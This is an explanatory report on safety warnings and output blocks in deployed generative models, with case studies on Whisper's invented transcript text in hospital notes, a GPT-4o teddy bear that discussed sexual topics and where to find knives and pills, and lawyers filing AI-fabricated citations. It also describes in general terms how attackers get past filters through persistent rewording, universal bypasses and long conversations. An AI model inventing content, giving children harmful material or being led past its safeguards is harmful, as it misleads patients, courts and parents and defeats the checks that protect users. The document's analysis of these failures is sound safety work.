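# Safety warnings and output blocks in deployed generative models, and how companies and users get past them

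## What warnings and output blocks are, and how they can fail

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Companies that offer these models add protections at the point of use, such as written rules, on-screen notices, filters, trained refusals and account bans. These deployment-side safeguards differ from protections that a company builds in earlier by choosing what the model learns. Some are warnings, which tell people about a limit or a risk but leave them free to go on. Others are output blocks, which stop a request or withhold its result. People get past both kinds, and no current generative AI system is immune to misuse even with safeguards, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

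Who is responsible for a safeguard depends on who runs it. The provider makes the model and offers or releases it. The deployer builds a product on a provider's model or uses the model in its own work. The user types the request. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does by making the GPT models and running ChatGPT, the chatbot built on them. The EU's AI Act defines the roles a little differently, so an app company that would ordinarily be called a deployer can be a provider under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces part of the Act, a company that builds its own AI system around somebody else's model is a "downstream provider", while a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes.

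### One request, step by step

Suppose a student asks a homework app which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A small company runs the app on a model it rents from a large provider. The student and the app are imaginary, but the safeguards are ones that OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describe in their own documents. The question is a useful example because a careful cleaner and a poisoner would word it in much the same way.

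The provider's usage policy, its written rules on what people may use the model for, applies before the student types a word. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a policy that covers areas such as child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity, with finer guidance for industries like healthcare and finance. The deployer has to pass the rules on. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for companies that build on Claude, advises them to make sure their customers understand the permitted uses. A usage policy cannot itself stop a request, but engineers train refusals and filters to match it, and it gives the provider grounds for cutting off someone's access.

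Providers can also check the account behind a request. A provider that runs its own chatbot can look at a user's history, but behind a deployer's app it may see only a stream of requests from one business customer. Anthropic lets deployers decide whether to send an ID for each user, and only suggests that apps require people to sign up. If the homework app has no sign-up, nobody checks the student at this stage. With an ID, the provider can act against one person. OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks* describes refusing all further GPT-5 requests from a single user's identifier to address suspicious biological or chemical activity. An account can also change how strict the model is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes a lower threshold for refusing requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and age-appropriate limits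 for those under 18. An account check cannot recognise bad intentions in a user with a clean record, or a banned person using a new name. OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the effectiveness of its block depends on the deployer's sign-up process.

The question now reaches an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels requests or outputs as allowed or blocked. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude that checks for one type of harm. When one detects a likely violation, the system can quietly add instructions that steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. In ChatGPT, the usual result is a warning to the user or a blocked reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The deployer can also add its own filter.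 Input classifiers are good at detecting requests that resemble known abuse. For known images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic can also compare an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with a database. Input classifiers do badly when the harm lies in a request's purpose rather than its wording, as with the student's question. GAO's general explanation is that generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one.

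If the classifier lets the question through, the model may still refuse to answer, because providers train models to refuse some requests. Refusals have improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get round a block by prompting), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose and ran the tests, which consist of deliberate attacks, so the figure does not show what share of real misuse gets through. It also covers refusals alone, without classifiers. Still, 8.5% is a lot to leave to the other layers. Refusing more often also has drawbacks. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, so that Claude does not shut down every conversation about self-harm. A sensible model would probably answer the student, with the advice a chemistry teacher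 would give.

An output classifier checks the answer before or while the user receives it. The provider usually runs it, and the deployer can add another. Unlike an input classifier, it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It cannot determine how the reader will use the text, and it can miss harmful information that someone pieces together from several harmless answers. OpenAI worked on this second weakness for Astra by improving how its safeguards handle context from multiple conversations.

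With a disclaimer, the user still gets the answer, perhaps above a line of small print warning that the model can make mistakes. The provider writes the disclaimer in its own product, and the deployer writes it in the app. Some disclaimers are more specific. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic found that Claude might give outdated information about voting and added a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source. Disclaimers don't block anything and at best change what a reader does next. GAO noted in an October 2024 assessment that developers admit in their documentation that their models are not fully reliable, but may emphasize new capabilities instead of advertising this.

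The last safeguard is review after the conversation has ended. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that look for signs of violations across its services, and trained staff who then assess the flagged accounts and conversations. Anthropic also summarises many interactions together and examines the summaries to find misuse that shows only in the aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Review can lead to a warning or a ban, and a deployer's whole organisation can lose access to OpenAI's models after repeated violations. Review can't undo an answer already given, but it can prevent the next request and show the provider what its filters missed.

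### Ignored, circumvented or absent

"The safeguard failed" can describe three different events, and each has its own remedy.

People sometimes ignore a warning on the screen or in a contract, whether or not they have read it, and doing so takes no skill. They are often deployers, since usage policies and model documentation are addressed mainly to companies that build products. Better wording may help a little, but a provider that needs the behaviour to stop has to replace the warning with a block.

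A bypass occurs when a user gets around a filter or refusal and obtains the result it was meant to stop. This may take some ingenuity, but experts GAO consulted in 2024 said that attackers need no advanced programming knowledge and may only need to be able to write a text prompt. A bypass may yield a single answer or, if it is universal, unlock a whole class of blocked behaviour. The remedy is a stronger block, or another one behind it.

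Some failures occur because no block was in place. This can easily happen when the provider of a model and the company deploying it divide the safety work between them. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude to limit users to a fixed set of prompts or a fixed body of documents, switch on additional safety filters, and suspend people who repeatedly break the rules, among other measures. These measures are optional, and a homework app that adopts none of them relies entirely on what the provider enforces centrally. The provider does not know that the app's users are children unless someone tells it. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, so the person running it can leave out the filters. In GAO's view, developers also have stronger commercial incentives to improve performance than to secure their models against misuse.

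These kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. A classifier may miss a plainly worded request, and from the outside it is hard to distinguish that from a bypass. Every ignored warning is also, in a sense, a missing block. The distinction still matters for blame. A user who defeats a competent filter bears most of the fault, but a company that sells a product without a cheap and obvious filter has a weak defence if it points to the small print.

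### Why warnings come last

Makers of physical products faced the same choice, and safety manuals included an answer by the 1980s. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) describes it as a sequence: design, guard, warn. The maker should first try to design out the hazard, for instance by replacing the flammable propellant in a can of hair spray. If no workable alternative exists, the maker should put a guard between the person and the hazard. A guard can be physical, like a barricade, or procedural, like requiring a doctor's prescription for a medicine. Another example is a punch press that moves only when the operator pushes two switches, one with each hand, which keeps fingers out from under the piston. The maker should then warn people about any hazard that remains.

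Warnings come last because a warning works only if the person sees or hears it, understands it, and is moved enough to act differently. A guard can fail at fewer points, and removing the hazard leaves none. Poston (2020), in *Guidance on the Application of Human Factors to Consumer Products*, written for the staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and for Health Canada, gives the same reasoning: built-in safety tends to last, guards can fail or "be circumvented", and people may not follow information. The *Hierarchy of Controls* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes for workplaces has five levels instead of three, but its upper levels also work better because they do not depend much on what people do.

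Reclining car seats show how companies can end up relying on warnings, the last option on the list, even when others are available. If a passenger lies back while the car is moving, the shoulder belt no longer touches the torso and the restraint becomes ineffective. According to Laughery and Wogalter, manufacturers could apparently build a seat that doesn't recline that far, at reasonable cost, or add an interlock that lets it recline only when the engine is off. Nearly all of them instead print a warning in the owner's manual, and studies show that most people are unaware of the danger. Manufacturers kept the feature because they believed customers want it and because a tired driver can park and lie down. A provider makes a similar trade when it keeps a popular capability and adds a warning to it.

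In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* calls the ordering "simplistic and obvious" and points out that plaintiffs' experts like to use it in court to argue that a manufacturer took the easy way out. Laughery and Wogalter themselves accept that cost, function and new hazards can rule out the safer design. They also reject the idea that a company must pick only one of the three. For example, a power station should have a fence and a sign on the fence. They object to a warning used in place of a better design that was available. Lawmakers seem to find the ordering sound enough. The AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, has the same sequence for systems it classes as high-risk: reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer.

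Removing the hazard from a generative model would mean building one that never learned the dangerous material, a decision that comes before any deployment safeguard. Classifiers and account checks are guards, and OpenAI's decision to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities is rather like a prescription requirement. Disclaimers are warnings. Usage policies are too, more or less, since Laughery and Wogalter put rules that a supervisor sets and enforces in the same class, as attempts to influence behaviour. Refusals are harder to place. The provider trains them into the model, which makes them look like design, but the model still has the knowledge and a bypass can bring it out, so it seems better to count them as guards.

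Providers rely heavily on guards because removing a dangerous capability can also remove a useful one. Hair spray can work well without a flammable propellant, but a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be useless to the people who repair them. As long as providers want to sell the useful part of a capability, they will try to separate good requests from bad ones, which is partly a statistical problem.

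### The arithmetic of blocking

In a hypothetical set of 10 million requests, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests stops 990 and misses 10. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it produces 99,990 false positives, or 101 for every correct block.

When harm is rare, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests can still block mostly harmless ones. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, it makes as many mistaken blocks as correct ones. For the general public, with harm at 1 in 10,000, its error rate on harmless requests would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 before mistaken blocks were as few as correct ones. This is one argument for OpenAI's approach with Astra, where the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts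 that the company considers higher risk. If the company's risk assessment is reasonably accurate, a larger share of the requests blocked from those accounts are harmful.

A blocked request is therefore weak evidence about the person who made it. In the example, a provider that banned every account on its first block would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Suppose a second classifier, with the same error rates but errors unrelated to those of the first, rechecked every flagged request. It would release all but about 1,000 of the harmless requests, but it would also let through about 10 additional harmful ones.

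False positives can disrupt legitimate work. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks with no obvious connection to security, but it did not estimate how often. Anthropic says that limiting enforcement on harmless content is one of the hard engineering problems in running classifiers over trillions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. A provider can also choose to block requests that only come close to the forbidden area, as a safety margin, which reduces misses but increases false positives.

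The other calculation concerns persistence. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a block holds 99% of the time and a person makes 100 independent tries against it. The probability that it holds every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that it fails at least once is about 63%. In general, a block that holds with probability *p* on each try fails at least once in *n* independent tries with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. For the 99% block, this probability passes 50% at 69 tries and 95% at 299. A block that holds 99.9% of the time lowers the risk over 100 tries to about 10%, but over 1,000 tries the risk is back at 63%. A 99% block is therefore enough for someone who tries twice, but gives little protection against someone who needs only one success and has time to make many tries.

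Real tries are not independent, however, and this cuts both ways.

Attackers see what the block rejected and change their approach, so their fiftieth try has a better chance than their first. GAO describes automated versions of this, in which generative systems reword a request and test the results until something works. Once someone finds a universal bypass, their chance of success on the next request is no longer 1%, and they can share the method with people who would never have found it. For both reasons, 63% is too low. Any estimate of harm that counts the first breach as a single leaked answer is also too low.

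Repeated attempts help an attacker less when they are near-copies of each other, as many are. In the extreme case where a block always stops 99% of possible requests and never stops the other 1%, someone who picks one request at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Failed attempts also leave traces that may lead the provider to treat the account more strictly or close it before the hundredth attempt. Providers can also learn from earlier attempts. OpenAI, for example, retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and runs a round-the-clock programme to deal with new ones.

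Which effect is larger probably depends on the attacker. Providers worry most about a patient user who varies the approach and can replace a lost account, and this user will succeed more often than the formula predicts. A casual user who repeats the same demand and then gives up will succeed less often.

Layers of safeguards also protect better when their failures are independent. Two blocks that each hold 99% of the time would together let through only 1 in 10,000 attempts if their failures were unrelated. Often the failures are related, because a disguise that gets past one model may well get past another with similar training. Sometimes one layer operates only after another has worked. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a system in which human experts review possible abuse only when a classifier has flagged it, so even very good reviewers cannot catch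 what the classifier missed.

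## Hospitals and toy makers that used OpenAI's models against its warnings

Most of the safeguards in the homework-app example work only if the provider can see the request. OpenAI often can't see requests to Whisper, its model for turning recorded speech into text. Companies can send recordings to OpenAI through its API, but Whisper is also an open-weight model, so they can run their own copy without OpenAI knowing. Hospitals used Whisper through another company to write notes on patients, although OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses. A toy maker later put GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbot models, into a teddy bear. OpenAI was able to cut off the toy maker's access, but did so only after outside testers had published what the bear would talk about.

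### Why Whisper writes things nobody said

Whisper's encoder converts the sound into numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the text so far. Using the text helps when a speaker mumbles, because the rest of the sentence often makes the word clear. But during a pause, when there is nothing to transcribe, the decoder may still write a likely next sentence, which engineers call a hallucination.

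OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In its documentation on the *Whisper* page of Hugging Face, a site where developers download open models, OpenAI hypothesizes that the model mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. It also blames the training data, a huge collection of recordings with transcripts of uneven quality.

### What the warning said

OpenAI's warning is in Whisper's model card, which describes the model and its limits. OpenAI advises people not to use the model in "high-risk domains" such as decision-making, because a transcription error there could lead to a seriously wrong result. OpenAI also strongly recommends that anyone deploying the model first test it thoroughly in their own field.

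API customers face a stricter rule than companies that download the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare IT News that the company's usage policies "prohibit use in certain high-stakes decision-making contexts", as Fox reports in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. The model card for the downloadable version only recommends against such use. An invented sentence is just as dangerous to a patient when it comes from a downloaded copy, but OpenAI can't enforce the same limits on both versions.

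Press accounts of the warning differ. The Associated Press (AP) wrote that OpenAI had warned that Whisper "should not be used" in high-risk domains, which is a fair paraphrase of the model card. IT Brew (2024) wrote that OpenAI's guidelines call for use "with caution in high-risk domains", a much weaker warning. This wording probably comes from a summary by Microsoft, which offers Whisper on its cloud platform. The same words appear in Microsoft's catalogue entries for *openai-whisper-large* and *openai-whisper-tiny-generic-cpu*, the second of which was updated in September 2025.

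Even under the original wording, a company could argue that its software only writes notes and that the doctor makes the decisions. This seems strained, since doctors write notes partly to inform later decisions by themselves and their colleagues, and an invented drug could mislead the next person to read the file. But OpenAI didn't name medical notes, and a deployer can easily read a vague recommendation, or a ban on "certain" contexts, in its own favour.

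### Nabla and the hospitals

By October 2024, OpenAI's advice had done little to hold back medical use of Whisper. According to the AP article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the US. The customers included the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The tool appeals to doctors because typing less gives them more time for patients.

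Nabla said that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It had trained the model further on medical language and required clinicians to quickly edit and approve each note, though it said this requirement could change. The further training suggests that Nabla ran its own copy of Whisper, in which case it was subject to OpenAI's advice but not the prohibition.

Clinician approval helps catch errors, but Nabla weakened that check by having its tool erase the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons". A clinician who doubted a sentence could check it only from memory. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit would probably notice a drug that doesn't exist, but an extra symptom that fits the rest of the story is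 much easier to miss.

The tool also summarised each conversation, which can introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect. Fox describes a comparison in which researchers examined summaries of 50 medical notes and found incorrect information in 21 of those by GPT-4o and 19 by Meta's Llama-3.

Burke and Schellmann established that a known fault, invented sentences in transcripts, had reached medical records on a large scale, with no recordings left to check the notes against. They did not identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence. They point out that the effect of the transcripts is hard to know because consultations are confidential.

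### How often it happens

The best measurement from that period is in *Careless Whisper*, a peer-reviewed paper that Koenecke, Choi and colleagues presented in June 2024 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. Schellmann is an author of both the paper and the AP story, so the two are not independent. The team used nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people in the US, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each, averaging ten seconds, and ran them through OpenAI's API in April and May 2023.

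The researchers looked for invented text by comparing two transcripts of each clip, because Whisper often invents different text each time. They picked out clips where the transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. In 38% of the invented passages, they found at least one of three kinds of harm: violent, sexual or stereotyping content; made-up names, relationships or health conditions; and false authority, such as a link to a website. After one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

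The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, a statistically significant difference. Silence seems to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the other group. In hospitals, patients who have difficulty speaking may therefore get less reliable transcripts than other patients.

The engineers and researchers AP interviewed gave far higher figures. One found hallucinations in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected, and another found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. These counts are informal, and they may be consistent with the 1% figure because they apply to whole transcripts rather than short clips. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second clips. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of some appearing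 in the consultation's transcript would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. For an hour-long meeting, it would be 97%.

This is not an estimate for Nabla, whose fine-tuned version may do much better. The interviews in the study, where people retold Cinderella among other things, were also not medical consultations. OpenAI's model improved during the study too. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced inventions. They also reran 250 clips drawn from the full set and found one new invention. A rate of 1 in 250 would still put an invention in about 30% of 15-minute visits, but a rate based on a single case is unreliable. Their count is probably too low, because their method missed any invention that Whisper repeated word for word in both runs.

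The researchers called invented text a problem specific to OpenAI, because services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented nothing on the same 187 clips. The test favoured those services, since the team had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, contradicts the claim more directly. It reports that four rival systems wrote text for between 25% and 36% of the files in a set of noise recordings, where the right answer was to write nothing.

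Whisper still invents text when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which large-v3, a later version of the model, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87% for the same version on their own test set and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The two initial rates presumably differ because the sounds and test conditions did. Neither rate applies to medical consultations, which are mostly speech but include silences while a doctor types or examines someone. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers train newer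 models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault may also spread to other products.

Deployers can reduce the risk with little effort. They can cut silent stretches before transcription and filter out the phrases that Whisper invents most often, which *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists for this purpose. They could also use the method from *Careless Whisper*, transcribing each recording twice and flagging passages that differ, and keep the audio at least until the clinician has signed the note. OpenAI can suggest these steps but can't require them of a company that runs its own copy of Whisper.

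### The teddy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys with built-in chatbots in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four toys, but one couldn't hold an internet connection. Adult researchers talked to the other three, sometimes briefly and sometimes for up to an hour. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, did worst. It ran on GPT-4o by default.

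When running on GPT-4o, the bear told testers where they were likely to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while suggesting that they ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it tended to offer a little information and change the subject, but in long ones it became sexually explicit. When a tester brought up one sexual topic, the bear would describe it in detail and then raise others the tester hadn't mentioned. Many news reports also repeated that Kumma explained how to light a match, but it was running on a model from Mistral, not OpenAI, when it did so.

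No child took part in these conversations, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to phrase questions as the testers did. The tests therefore can't show how often children hear such responses. Notebookcheck mentions an unverified suggestion that the testers had deliberately jailbroken the bear. The testers did push the bear, but pressure alone doesn't explain why it introduced new sexual themes after an adult mentioned one.

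The other two toys suggest that much depended on the toy maker. Miko 3, a small robot, forgot most of a conversation after a few exchanges, which made it duller but also meant that nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (no relation to the chatbot), kept clear limits even in long sessions. Curio doesn't make clear which model Grok uses, but it lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so Grok may well have used an OpenAI model too.

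Before publication, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that build children's products on its models. OpenAI cited its usage policies, which require these companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content. It said it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether companies have to use those tools. OpenAI also confirmed that it does not allow children under 13 to use any of its models, which seems inconsistent with letting toy makers build on them.

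Within a week of the report, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, but the bear was back on sale within a month, as Ars Technica reported on 12 December in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy said it had upgraded its filters, according to Fox News. FoloToy also stated on its website that the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP.

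The new version did better when PIRG retested it, and Kumma was among the toys that had improved in PIRG's 2026 tests, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026). The suspension and the bad publicity came within days of each other, and either may have contributed to the improvement. The suspension could not keep the bear off the market, because FoloToy had other AI models to choose from.

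### Rules and laws in 2026

For a March 2026 report, PIRG researchers next tested the providers by applying for developer access to several companies' models, in one case under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. They required only basics such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

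AI providers differ more in their rules for children's products than in how they check that developers follow them. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, Google's model. OpenAI allows children's products as long as the deployer protects the children. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an NBC News story, reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised a leading AI model inside. Some of these claims may be false. For example, FoloToy was again advertising an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been lying, or it may have opened an account under another name. Outsiders can't tell which, and OpenAI did not explain further.

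Other tests in 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond one bear. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media for families, judged 27% of the outputs it collected from AI toys unsuitable for children, although every toy had some guardrails. The rate would be lower in ordinary play, because testers deliberately look for failures. In November PIRG reported on seven toys, two of which became sexually explicit in long conversations. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the guardrails on the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes and those on the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. Switching the panda off and on didn't erase its long-term memory, so a small child could continue a conversation that an older brother had started. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down their listings for the toys after PIRG shared its findings.

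Lawmakers have mostly targeted the toys themselves. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive marketing of AI toys and to investigate violations of children's privacy law. On 10 September California's governor signed SB 867, which bans making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot (roughly, one that can sustain a human-like relationship with its user). The ban covers products for children under 16 and lasts until 1 January 2031, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026). A maker can't comply by adding filters, parental controls or time limits, as National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains. It has to remove the companion features. This is the first step of the old safety hierarchy, designing out the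 hazard. California appears to have skipped the other two, guarding against the hazard and warning about it, because it doubted they would work.

A second California law, SB 1119, requires risk assessments, parental controls and eventually independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. It puts these duties on the "operator", defined as whoever makes the chatbot available to a user in California, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. For a product that runs on a rented model, the operator seems more likely to be the deployer than the company that trained the model, though a court might disagree. New York's legislature has passed a moratorium on AI toys, and a federal bill would ban chatbots in toys, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*.

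### What a provider can enforce, and what it should check

OpenAI had power over FoloToy because it ran the model on its own servers, and it has no such power over someone who has downloaded Whisper. One recent version was downloaded 4.2 million times from Hugging Face in one month of 2024, according to Burke and Schellmann, and the licence lets companies use the model commercially without asking OpenAI. OpenAI can fix the API for every customer at once, but a fix to Whisper reaches only those who choose to install it. OpenAI concedes in the model card that after release "it is impossible to restrict access to only “intended” uses". Cloud companies that host Whisper, such as Microsoft and Oracle, can set conditions for their own customers, but a deployer can avoid those conditions by running the model itself.

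One argument for requiring providers to check their API customers is that providers know about risks their customers may not. OpenAI says that its chatbot isn't for children under 13, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A small toy company may not know either of these things. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, complained in WTKR's *New report warns parents about popular holiday toys* that the guardrails are left to "some third party that you've never heard of". It takes little effort to ask a new customer who will use the product.

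There are decent arguments on the other side. The deployer designs the product, chooses its customers and earns money from the sale, so it is the obvious one to blame when a toy bear talks about sex. Customers can lie on a form. Thorough vetting would slow down thousands of harmless businesses, and those OpenAI rejected could switch to another provider, as FoloToy did, and the new provider might be less careful. OpenAI could also say that it already does some checking. It told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors.

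Customers lying about what they are building is a smaller problem than it seems, at least for toys. Many toy companies advertised the model's name on their product pages, and PIRG found them by searching. A provider could run the same search and ask each seller which account it uses. Asking customers at sign-up whether they are building for children would also help, even if some lied, because the provider could apply stricter filters to those who said yes, as OpenAI already does for users it knows to be under 18.

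A reasonable duty would therefore be modest and grow with the provider's control. For an API, the provider would ask who the intended users are, turn on child settings by default if they are children, and test long conversations before a toy goes on sale. It would also confirm publicly when a suspended company is still advertising a model it can no longer use. The evidence from one bear and a few dozen toys doesn't justify fully inspecting every customer.

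The provider of a downloadable model must meet almost all of its duty before release, while it can still fix a fault or hold the model back. OpenAI might have reduced the risk by naming medical notes in its warning and shipping Whisper with stricter handling of silence. After release, it is the buyer who can insist on safeguards. For example, a hospital can refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier keeps the audio until a doctor has approved the note, which OpenAI could only recommend in its model card.

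## Lawyers who filed invented cases, and experiments on disclaimers

OpenAI put its advice about Whisper in a document that few doctors had any reason to open. ChatGPT's warning is harder to miss, because the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are on the screen where people type. Yet lawyers have filed hundreds of court papers containing cases or quotations that an AI system made up. Lawyers should be better than most people at acting on the warning, because they learn to check their sources, anyone can look up a published court decision, and a judge can fine a lawyer who cites a false one.

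The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers handed over supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

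### Sixteen invented quotations in one brief

Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) describes a more recent case in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Robert Fletcher sued a credit agency and a lender, saying that someone had stolen his identity to open a car-finance account. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, hadn't done a minimal investigation before suing, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the defendants' legal fees. Jaffer appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where his colleague Heather Hersh signed a reply brief full of material that nobody had checked.

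The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The decisions Hersh cited were real, unlike those in *Mata*. She attributed several invented sentences to the US Supreme Court and one to her opponent's brief. She also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty like Jaffer's, when it had upheld one. Elrod writes that false quotations from real cases are now a common form of the problem, and that wholly fake cases were easier to recognise.

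The court had no reason to doubt that Hersh learned of the errors only when it pointed them out in December 2025, but it didn't believe her explanation for them. She first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. When the judges asked about AI directly, she admitted using it, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges had searched the case summaries in the free databases she named and found none of the quotations, and two of her other sources were AI products. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had taken no steps to verify it. In February 2026 they ordered her to pay $2,500 for the unchecked brief and her evasive answers.

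This history doesn't make clear whether Hersh ever saw a chatbot's disclaimer. Elrod thought it hardly mattered by then what a lawyer had read. If ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, she wrote, "it is certainly no longer so".

A committee of Fifth Circuit judges had already drafted a rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare it or that a human had checked the AI's text. In many of the 13 public comments, people called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information. The court dropped the rule and posted a notice on its website reminding lawyers to review their filings. Elrod now describes the problem as "getting worse—not better". The certificate might have made Hersh check her brief, but perhaps not, since she signed it even though existing rules already required it to be accurate.

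### Lawyers who knew the risk

Some lawyers claim ignorance. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy case from July 2025, a lawyer named Nield said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases, according to the court's opinion as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The judge imposed a $5,500 penalty and ordered him and a senior colleague to take a course on the dangers of AI. If he was telling the truth, the notice on ChatGPT's screen had not made him aware of the risk.

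The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft the lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decision, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A general disclaimer would probably have added little, since his clerk had already told him about specific errors in the draft and he still trusted Claude to fix them.

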